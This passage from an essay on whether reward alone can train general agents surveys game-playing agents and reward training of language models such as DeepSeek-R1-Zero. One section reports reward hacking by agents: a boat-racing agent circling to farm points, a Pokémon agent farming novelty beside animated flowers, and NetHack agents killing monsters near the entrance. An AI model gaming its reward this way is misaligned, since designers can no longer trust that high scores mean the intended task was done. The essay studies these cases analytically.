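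A *curriculum* changes the order of the tasks but not the reward. The agent first starts one choice from the end, where it needs at most two tries. It then starts two choices from the end, and so on, for at most 80 tries in all. Someone usually has to arrange the stages, as parents and schools do, but in self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, so no one has to plan them.

*Curiosity* rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. It works well when each step of progress looks new to the agent. If each right choice leads to a new room and each wrong one leads back to the start, an agent seeking novelty will get through all forty rooms. Curiosity doesn't help with a combination lock that looks the same until it opens. Hamidi and Deacon favour a more radical version, modelled on evolution, in which the search has no objective and keeps whatever is viable and different.

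Prior knowledge narrows the search. If the agent can rule out all but one in a billion of the sequences, searching through forty choices takes about as long as searching through ten. Roitblat points out that AlphaZero started with a lot of such knowledge. Its designers supplied the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them, so it never had to discover that players take turns or that stones may not be stacked. Silver and colleagues point out that an agent can also pick up useful knowledge as it goes, for instance by watching others.

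Whether this help is compatible with "reward alone" depends on where it comes from. A curriculum is compatible if it consists of tasks and other agents in the environment, without demonstrations or labels. Curiosity is also a reward, but judging what is unfamiliar often requires a separate network trained to predict, which is a module. Shaping depends on whether the smaller rewards are general. It seems fair to count pain and sweetness as reward because they help with thousands of tasks, but forty hand-written rewards for forty particular choices are effectively labels. Human text and demonstrations break the rule for training from scratch. Innate knowledge does too, though it is compatible with the claim about humans if that claim covers only what a person learns within a lifetime.

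## Agents trained by reward alone in simulated worlds

The closest tests of the learnability claim come from agents that start with random weights and learn in games and simulators. The best-known agents don't quite test the hypothesis, because their designers reused one algorithm but trained a new network for each task. Researchers have much less often tried training a general network, which has to do all its tasks with the same weights.

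### One algorithm, a new network for each task

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) was really three networks, one each for chess, shogi and Go, and the chess network couldn't play Go at all. Each network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for every move and a guess v at the final result. A search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and arrives at improved move probabilities π. When the game ends with result z (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the weights to shrink this quantity, along with a small penalty on large weights:

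(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Reducing (z − v)² brings the network's predicted result, v, closer to the game's actual result, z. Reducing −Σ π log p brings the network's move probabilities, p, closer to those produced by the search, π. Much of AlphaZero's training therefore consists of learning to imitate its own search, which plays slightly better than the network does alone. It played about 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

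Reward led AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go, to some of the same moves as people. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver recalls that during its 40 days of training, the program rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for better ones of its own. This is only weak evidence that it learned as people do, since a different way of learning could lead to the same good moves.

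MuZero (2019) kept the search but replaced the game rules it relied on with a learned model that predicts rewards, results and good moves. DeepMind trained it on the same board games and on 57 Atari games, again with a separate network for each game.

DreamerV3 has been tested on a wider range of tasks. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran it with identical settings on over 150 tasks, including Atari games, mazes and simulated robots. It has three networks. A world model learns to compress what the agent observes and to predict what will follow each action. An actor trains on 16-step sequences generated by the world model. A critic estimates the reward that would come after each sequence ends.

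DreamerV3's most impressive result is in Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated world, where an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to dig up a diamond. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found one within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play, without human demonstrations or a curriculum. But the agent earned a reward for each of twelve items, from a log to an iron pickaxe to the diamond itself. Someone who knew the route had to choose these intermediate rewards, a technique called shaping. Hafner and colleagues also used a version of the game in which blocks break more easily, because breaking a block normally requires holding down a key, and an agent that acts partly at random rarely does that for long.

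*TransDreamerV3* (2025) says DreamerV3 solves the diamond task only occasionally, and suggests that it lacks long-term memory. This can be true even if DreamerV3 found a diamond at some point in training, because that is much easier than finding one in most games.

Hafner and colleagues also tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks while preventing either reward signals or the reconstruction of observations from shaping the world model's internal representations. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. The agent still learned from reward, which trained its actor, but the result fits the view that a learner gets most of its knowledge from prediction and uses reward to decide what to do. DreamerV3 isn't a general network either, because each task gets new weights and its three networks have their own learning signals. Hafner and colleagues leave a single world model for all domains to future work.

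People designed the learning rule in these systems, but Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to find one in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. In their system, DiscoRL, a second network sets the targets used to update an agent's weights, and an outer loop adjusts that network so that the agents it trains earn more reward. The resulting rule has agents predict things that nobody specified, such as upcoming large rewards and how uncertain the agent's own policy will soon be.

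*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a commentary on the work, reports that the rule scored 13.86 on Atari, where 1 conventionally stands for a human tester, and beat earlier hand-designed rules. The rule also worked on games outside its original training set, and a version developed on more varied games did better. Developing a learning rule in this way looks a little like evolution's part in setting up the brain, and it means designers no longer have to supply the rule themselves. But each game still gets its own network, so the work leaves open whether one network could play them all.

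### One network, many games

In 2018 Matteo Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network, with a single set of weights, on 57 Atari games, and it exceeded the median human score. They tested it on the games it had trained on. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues wanted a network that could play games it had never seen in training.

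XLand is a simulated 3D playground with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players. Each player's goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The network receives a first-person view and a coded version of the goal, and during training it earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the goal holds.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of games failed, since most games were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Stooke and colleagues filtered the games, keeping only those on which the agent already did better than random play but could still improve. Early in training, they also used "self reward-play", in which an agent that had achieved a goal was rewarded for undoing it, then for achieving it again, and so on, which gave it a reason to keep handling objects. Without the filter and self reward-play, the agent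 learned no meaningful policy. The full training ran through five generations, with each new generation at first partly imitating the best agent of the last.

The final agent earned some reward in every test game that a person could solve. This is an easy standard to meet, since one successful step out of 900 would count. The agent also played hide-and-seek and capture the flag reasonably well without having trained on either.

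In one test, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues mention that this apparent insight may have been just a habit of moving objects around when stuck. This is also a single hand-picked episode, so it shows that such behaviour can happen but not how often.

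### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) is the closest thing to a direct test of the hypothesis. It is one network that learns new games in a few minutes without changing its weights (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*).

AdA's version of XLand adds rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The game can hide some or all of these rules, and some combinations destroy an object that the agent needs. An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can use what it learned in its next attempt. During training it gets one to six attempts at each game. As with two-armed bandits, reward should favour a policy that experiments early and uses the results later.

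AdA's memory is a transformer, the design behind most language models, which gives the network direct access to earlier moments. It covers about 1,800 steps, or four minutes. The main single-player version of AdA has 353 million weights.

Bauer and colleagues generated 25 billion games in advance. An automatic procedure keeps an archive of the games on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and trains the agent on them. The games in this curriculum become more complicated as the agent improves, without anyone planning the sequence.

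A smaller teacher network first learns from scratch by the same method as AdA. For its first four billion steps, AdA also trains to match the teacher's action probabilities. Part of AdA's training signal is therefore imitation, but the teacher learned from reward and was never trained on human play, so AdA doesn't learn from human demonstrations, even indirectly.

AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is about 420 years of continuous play at 7.5 steps per second of game time. The teacher trained for another 105 years of play. The whole process took five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips, and AdA was still improving when training ended.

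Bauer and colleagues then removed or changed these ingredients:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A plain recurrent network in place of the transformer | The agent failed to adapt; adding attention to the recurrent network restored most of the ability. |
| Games drawn at random, with no curriculum | Scores were much lower, on the first attempt and on later ones. |
| No teacher | A large network did worse than one less than a tenth of its size. |
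| A smaller set of training games | Scores fell, and the larger network suffered more. |
| Training with up to 24 attempts per game in place of 6 | The agent kept improving for over half an hour, where it had previously stopped after 13 attempts. |

A large network and a reward weren't enough. Without the teacher, the network's size hurt performance, which is evidence against relying on size alone.

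Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 human players, who tried 30 hand-written games after a tutorial of 23 others. Median scores for both AdA and the players rose with more attempts, and AdA's rose at least as steeply. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers had also used AdA's performance on hand-written games to choose its training settings, which gives it a slight advantage. Even so, this is good evidence that reward can train one network to explore an unfamiliar problem and exploit what it finds about as quickly as people do.

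AdA's results are much weaker evidence about range. Bauer and colleagues count more than 10⁴⁰ possible games, but all of them use the same controls, three colours, a few shapes and a few relations such as "near" and "hold", so the count is a poor measure of variety. People solved a game that required using one object as a tool to move another. AdA didn't, probably because that situation almost never came up in training. The human players had never trained in XLand before the tutorial, but they had a lifetime's experience of using objects to move other objects.

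### What agents learn from each other

In 2020 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used competition as a curriculum, training two teams to play hide-and-seek in a room with movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended on whether the seekers could see the hiders, with a penalty for straying outside the play area. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over. The seekers eventually found they could stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor because of a quirk in how the simulator applied forces. The hiders found they could get rid of a ramp by pushing it through the wall at a corner.

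This is tool use by any ordinary definition, and the agents learned it from a very simple reward. But the designers had provided objects useful for hiding, and actions for grabbing them and locking them in place. The agents also received the objects' positions as numbers, so they did not have to learn to recognise a ramp.

Reward produces competition more easily than cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players might each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Dharna and colleagues report that when the same pair of ordinary learners plays this game repeatedly, they settle into permanent defection, though both would earn three times as much by cooperating. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues designed a learning rule that made each agent account for how its actions would affect the other's learning. Agents trained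 with this rule discovered tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then retaliates.

Physical behaviour is similarly mixed. In 2022 Siqi Liu and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated humanoids to play two-a-side football, and the humanoids learned to dribble, pass and coordinate. But they weren't trained from scratch, because their movements started from recordings of human footballers and they practised separate drills before playing matches. Without such help, a humanoid can learn odd ways of moving. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sumeet Batra and colleagues, looking for varied ways of walking, removed the rule that ended a run when the robot fell. The humanoid lay down and slid along on its hips, with its feet barely touching the ground. Reward for moving forward produces a human gait only if the body, the ground and the penalty for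 effort make that gait the best one.

Agents can learn to imitate through reward, so learning by reward and learning by imitation are not entirely separate. In 2022 DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team placed agents in a world where they had to visit coloured spheres in an order that a scripted expert knew but they did not. The agents received rewards only for visiting the right spheres, not for copying the expert, but they learned to follow it and to continue along the route after it had left. They could also follow a human player, though no humans had appeared in training. The researchers helped by making the expert disappear at intervals and by training the network to predict the expert's position as an extra task.

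Agents can also invent signals. In the simplest signalling game, a sender sees an object and sends a symbol with no preset meaning. A receiver guesses the object from the symbol, and both get a reward of 1 if the guess is right. With two objects and two symbols, random play earns 0.5 on average. Training on reward can raise this to 1, as the agents come to use a different symbol for each object. Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues obtained similar results with photographs in 2017.

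These codes fall far short of language. Suppose there are nine objects, in three colours and three shapes. The agents could invent nine unrelated names, or three colour words and three shape words, which would also let them describe a combination they had never met. Both codes earn full reward on the nine familiar objects, so the reward doesn't favour the reusable words. Satwik Kottur and colleagues found in 2017 that their agents combined words consistently only after the researchers restricted the vocabulary and took away one agent's memory. In 2019 Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents used their longest messages for the most common inputs, whereas common words in human languages tend to be short. Penalising long messages corrected this. A better reward may therefore bring the codes closer to language, but these agents still only name things and don't ask questions, tell stories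 or discuss past events.

### Planning-like behaviour in a foraging agent

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied trained agents roughly as a zoologist would study animals. In their simulated world, ForageWorld, an agent has to find cows to eat and water to drink, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. It sees only a small window of a large map. Its reward at each step is

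r = 0.1 × (1 + s_health + s_food + s_drink + s_energy)

where each s is 1 if that quantity is above half its maximum and −1 if it is below. An agent with all four in good order earns 0.5 per step. If it gets hungry, it earns 0.3, and if all four are low, it loses 0.3. This is one of the more lifelike rewards in the field, as it describes a body's needs and leaves the agent to find out how to meet them.

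The agents were "model-free", meaning they had no separate model of the world with which to look ahead. In new arenas, with their weights fixed, they first explored in widening loops, rather like ants or bees searching for a lost nest. They then returned to known feeding places by direct routes, preferring places where they had eaten less and avoiding those where they had met more predators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could use the network's internal state alone to estimate where an agent would be some way into the future. Small networks and networks without memory did considerably worse.

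Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this "planning-like", which seems suitably cautious, since an agent's movements may be predictable because of habit more than deliberation. The agents' choices between feeding places are better evidence of planning, because they depended on what had happened earlier in that arena. The behaviour needed no planning module. In some runs, though, the network was trained to predict its own position as well as to earn reward, and removing the prediction task hurt performance in large arenas.

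### What the designers supplied

None of these systems started with only a network and a reward:

| System | Reward | Other things supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Win, draw or loss | Rules, board encoding, list of moves, search method |
| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | Twelve items on the way to a diamond | Simulator, set of actions, easier block-breaking, reconstruction task |
| DiscoRL | Game scores | Games for discovering the rule, outer training loop |
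| XLand agents (2021) | Each step on which the goal holds | Coded goals, game filter, self reward-play, a part of the network for handling goals |
| AdA | Each step on which the goal holds | Coded goals and visible rules, curriculum procedure, teacher network |
| Hide-and-seek | Whether seekers can see hiders, with a penalty for leaving the play area | Boxes and ramps, grab and lock actions, object positions |
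| Humanoid football | Drills and match results | Recordings of human movement, sequence of drills |
| Cultural transmission | Visiting spheres in the right order | Scripted expert, position-prediction task |
| ForageWorld | Health, food, drink and energy | Simulator, set of actions, position-prediction task in some runs |

Some of this help seems compatible with the hypothesis. Every learner needs a world and a body, and children don't design theirs either. The self-adjusting curricula are also compatible with it, but the recordings of footballers are not. Coded goals are a harder case, because they define exactly what counts as success in a form the agent can use immediately.

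### When agents exploit the reward

Agents often earn reward in ways their designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues collect many examples. In one, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there indefinitely. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

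Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, rewarding it for reaching screens that looked new. It left the first room quickly, then got stuck in the starting town beside some animated flowers and water. The animation kept producing slightly different screens, so the agent could earn novelty rewards without going anywhere. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent resumed exploring.

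Both cases seem to show only that the reward was badly chosen. The CoastRunners agent was very good at what it was trained to do, and a reward for winning would have removed its reason to circle. The comparison with human players is also slightly unfair, because points are only part of a human player's reward. People want to win, get bored, and may feel silly driving a burning boat in circles. Exploiting a reward is not especially inhuman either, as people's behaviour at slot machines shows.

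These cases count against the idea that almost any simple reward will produce rich behaviour. Silver and colleagues' pebble collector founds a corporation because its world offers no easier way to get more pebbles. The CoastRunners agent had an easier way to get reward and learned little else. Requiring a sufficiently complicated world is a reasonable defence, but complicated worlds also have easy ways to get reward.

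Whidden could fix the novelty reward because he already knew what exploring looked like. If designers keep correcting a reward until the agent behaves like a person, they gradually write human behaviour into it. The reward then becomes more like the copying reward, which makes the possibility claim trivial.

Sometimes neither the true goal nor a substitute works well as a reward. NetHack is a dungeon game that a player wins by retrieving an amulet and escaping with it. Dharna and colleagues note that this happens so rarely that rewarding it alone gives a learning agent no usable signal. Researchers therefore tend to reward the game's score, but in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed near the entrance and killed monsters instead of seeking the amulet. This is a problem for the learnability claim itself, not just a result of carelessness.

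### What from-scratch agents have not shown

Bauer and colleagues hoped that AdA would lead to a "foundation model" for reinforcement learning, a single network that people could apply to many new control problems, as they do with language models. Three years later, Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, still describe such models as missing. They propose to generate artificial decision problems in bulk and train a network on those. Their prototype solves a small grid maze in a median of 6 attempts, compared with 1,205 for Q-learning, a standard algorithm. This is a promising way to get fast adaptation, but the prototype's problems have at most a few dozen states, all fully visible, and it learns by copying optimal policies that a separate program has computed, not from reward.

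Much of the field has moved towards human data. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents pretrained knowledge as a way for agents to explore more sensibly than they could from scratch. Hafner's next system, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned from recordings of human play to find diamonds in Minecraft. This shift may only mean that human data is useful and easy to obtain, but it leaves the strict learnability claim with few recent tests. No published agent trained from scratch seems to handle a clearly wider range of tasks than AdA.

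These agents still fall far short of human-like behaviour. None has learned anything like a human language, either from others or by inventing one. None has used a single set of weights to play Go, find diamonds in Minecraft and control a humanoid body, let alone transferred what it learned in one of these tasks to another. AdA's longest test episodes lasted about half an hour, and it forgot everything it had found out when each one ended. No agent has yet been shown to build up knowledge and relationships over months. These agents also mostly pursue goals that somebody else has chosen. For example, AdA will work out how to get a purple sphere if it is given a coded instruction to hold it, whereas a child might well ignore the sphere and make up a different game.

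## Reward training of networks that first learned from human text

The broadest general networks of 2026 learned to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, before they received any reward. A single network can hold a conversation, translate a poem, write software, describe a photograph and prove a previously unproved theorem. This range is far closer to a human's than AdA's is, but it is much harder to tell how much of the behaviour comes from reward.

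### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining shows it real text and adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more likely. To write something, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. It is therefore already a policy before it receives any reward, with the text so far as the history and the next token as the action.

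Reward training continues from those weights. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often work out the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the program on test cases. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used a method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, usually 16. Each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, and its *advantage* is

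Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. A pointless step in a right answer gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Over many groups this tends to average out, because pointless steps appear in wrong answers too.

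Two restraints keep the model from changing too fast. *Clipping* removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from an earlier copy of itself. GRPO also has no critic, which would usually be about as large as the model itself, so in that respect it is closer to the one-network hypothesis than DreamerV3 is.

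If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that is right on 2% of its tries gets at least one right answer in about 28% of groups of 16, which is enough to start learning. A network with random weights would produce gibberish every time, so pretraining solves the problem of getting a first reward.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers had usually shown a pretrained model many worked examples before rewarding it. DeepSeek skipped that step for a model called R1-Zero because it suspected that human examples might limit what the model would try. It told the model to reason first and then answer, and rewarded only correct answers and the right layout. The model trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

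Reward training raised the DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%, well above that of the average human entrant. The model's answers also became much longer. It began to check its work and try alternatives, and it often wrote "wait" before going back over a step. DeepSeek had not rewarded any of these habits directly.

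This is an impressive result for reward training, but "Zero" refers only to the missing demonstrations. The base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek attributes the result to pretraining, which enables the model to generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning, which then finds and strengthens the good ones.

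The base model mattered a lot. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, but they did not improve on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Size wasn't the only factor. A 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% on AIME through reward training, compared with 7.9% for its developer's instruction-trained version. DeepSeek chose that model because it predated the first publicly released reasoning models, so it could not have learned to imitate them from text on the web.

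R1-Zero improved in subjects with checkable answers but got worse at following precise instructions, scoring 46.6% on a test of this skill, compared with 58.6% for the base model. It also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same line of reasoning and was weak at open-ended writing. To make R1, its finished product, DeepSeek added training on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning that people had helped to rewrite, then more supervised training, then rewards from networks that score responses for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 83.3% on the same instruction test.

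R1 tends to reason as "I", whereas R1-Zero more often used "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek warns that this style mostly reflects its engineering and doesn't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. So some of what seems most human about R1 came from imitating examples. Such qualities are difficult to reward directly, because no program can check whether a letter of condolence is good. DeepSeek used the reward model it had trained to judge helpfulness for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use might teach R1 to exploit the reward model.

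### Whether reward adds new abilities

Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2% of its tries. The probability that it solves the problem at least once in 256 tries is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%. Reward training that raises its success rate to 90% per try makes the model far more useful, but need not give it a new ability.

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to compare base models with their reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained versions solved more problems when each model had one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained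 version when both had 128 tries.

Reward training can raise a model's average score while making it worse at some of the problems it was rewarded for solving. For example, a base model might solve one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. If training raised the first rate to 95% and the second fell to zero, the average on a single try would rise from 25.5% to 47.5%. But with 256 tries at each problem (pass@256), the base model would solve 96% of the problems on average and the trained model only half. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during training, as single-try scores on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

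With so many tries, a model might also reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck doesn't explain the result. They also found that the base model could already produce long, self-correcting solutions to hard AIME problems, which suggests that R1-Zero's "wait" did not come entirely from reward.

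Other evidence supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a small base model could solve, within 64 tries, each of 29 GSM8K problems that it had got right only after reward training. Much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reported significant gains in mathematics from training on very few problems, even just one. A single problem can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

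Whether an ability was "already there" before reward training is a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that typing tokens at random would eventually solve any problem. If a solution has 100 tokens and there are 100,000 possible tokens, the probability of typing it at random is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Many other solutions would also be correct, but far too few to change the odds much. Pretraining might raise the probability of success from around that level to 1 in 50, and reward training might then raise it to 9 in 10. Measured crudely by how many times the probability is multiplied, almost all of the improvement comes from pretraining. But reward training would make the network much more reliable, and reliability is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by ability.

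### Building new procedures from old parts

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short or too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia made this case in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed however many tries it was given. However, nobody knows everything in a large model's pretraining data, so a skill that seems new might be one the starting model already had but rarely showed.

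Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this difficulty in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by inventing a symbol game and pretraining a small network on nothing else. The rules let a player replace certain strings with single letters, so "ae" might become "c", and "bc" might become "a". They pretrained the network on random sequences of legal single steps. In reward training, they gave it a long string, and it received a reward of 1 if it reduced the string to the right letter. The network could not solve the harder problems one step at a time within its limit of 256 tokens, so it had to find shortcuts, such as turning "bae" into "a" in one move.

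On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained network solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 tries each. After reward training, it solved problems at those levels within 16 tries. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every move, and found that the network first got better at single steps, then combined them into valid shortcuts, then reused the shortcuts on new problems. They compare this to the way chess players learn to see several pieces as one pattern.

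A copy trained to imitate its own successful answers improved faster at first but then stalled, having picked up many invalid shortcuts. An answer can succeed by luck despite containing a bad move, and a learner that copies only successes will copy that move too. GRPO also lowers the probability of moves that are common in failures, which seems to be why it did better.

The result carried over to Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. Reward training let it solve 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve step by step, with 16 tries at each. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 tries at each. The trained model also correctly used one kind of shortcut that training had never required.

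This is good evidence that training with reward can create procedures that were practically absent before. The example is somewhat artificial, since the harder problems were hard mainly because of the token limit, and the network already knew every step. But much human skill also comes from combining familiar steps. The results are compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings if brief training on familiar mathematics mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, while longer training on tasks that require new combinations of steps can produce those combinations.

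### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved even when its rewards were random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

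One explanation for the gains from random rewards is clipping, which limits how much each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 60% can rise by 12 percentage points, but one with a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes working through problems in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. On this account, stronger models benefit more because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong.

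Memorisation probably explains part of the result. When researchers showed the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The test was very likely in the Qwen model's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the random rewards switch the model into recalling memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the Qwen model's starting score was probably too low, because the usual chat format suits it badly. Some of the apparent improvement may just come from adapting to that format.

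But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, since Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one experiment, they gave random rewards and replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model had no problems to practise on and no information about which answers were right, so it presumably settled into a better way of using what it already knew.

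These are the best runs, and the averages are less striking. Across twelve saved copies of the model from late in its pretraining, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points for only three copies. Even so, a higher score after reward training shows that the model learned something from the reward only if a random reward fails to produce the same improvement.

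### Changing the pretraining and keeping the reward

Mao and colleagues also applied the same reward training to copies of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, that its developers had saved at different points in pretraining. For a copy that had trained on 34 billion tokens, 500 steps of correctly rewarded arithmetic practice raised the score by 0.4 points on average. For a copy that had trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, the same practice raised it by 79.5 points, from 2.5%. The network size, reward and algorithm were the same for both copies.

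A model's starting score was a poor guide to how much it would gain. Two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Evidently, predicting text had prepared one of them to learn arithmetic in a way its score didn't reflect. The final ability can't sensibly be split into a percentage from pretraining and a percentage from reward, because the later copy would have stayed at 2.5% without reward, and reward achieved almost nothing when there was too little pretraining.

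The content and order of pretraining matter as well as the amount. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often one string-shortening step followed another in their network's pretraining data. When such steps rarely came in sequence, reward training never reliably produced shortcuts. A control network pretrained on about as many shortening steps as a successful one, but with more of them in isolation, also did poorly. The pretraining data had to include steps arranged into something like a procedure, as well as individual steps.

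*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, reports a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Yandex pretrained models with and without examples of software tools in use, then gave both the same supervised training and the same kind of reward training. The model pretrained with the examples was more stable in later training and reached a higher level of performance. Yandex gives no figures for this comparison, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't show how large the effect is.

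Yandex gives figures for a final stage of pretraining on worked reasoning. Before this stage, the model solved 33.3% of the AIME 2026 problems at least once in 32 tries. Afterwards it solved 96.7%. The stage trained the model by prediction, without reward, but the gain probably still depended partly on earlier reward training. Strong AI models had written much of the reasoning, and those models had very probably learned to reason partly through reward. The pretraining data also included records from Yandex's own reinforcement learning runs.

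The distinction between learning from human text and learning from reward has blurred, because a model can now learn by prediction from text that another model learned to write by reward. This makes it harder to attribute the abilities of recent models to either method. It doesn't support the claim about training from scratch, however, because the chain of training still starts with human text.

### One network for games, conversation and robots

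Gato, DeepMind's 2022 network, was an early attempt to have a single set of weights produce very different behaviours. It had 1.2 billion weights and trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind turned all the data into tokens, including images and joint movements, and trained the network to predict the next token. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on 450 of the tasks.

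Gato is good evidence that one general network can hold many kinds of behaviour, though it did many of them only moderately well. It learned them by imitating recorded behaviour, not from reward. For most of the games and simulated robots, the recordings came from specialist agents that had learned by reinforcement. Much of the behaviour was therefore first learned from reward, but in separate networks.

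SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, combines the two methods more closely. This agent is built on the language model Gemini and plays 3D video games by viewing the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can follow conversational instructions, talk about what it is doing, and act sensibly in games it did not train on. It first learned from recordings of people playing. It could then improve in new games through trial and error, with Gemini proposing tasks and estimating how well each attempt went.

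Estimating rewards removes the need for a designer to write a reward for every task, which was a serious limitation of AdA. But the model that estimates them learned from human text, so SIMA 2 relies on human data for both its initial behaviour and its rewards. If it learns to tidy a virtual house, that may be partly because people have written so much about what a tidy house looks like.

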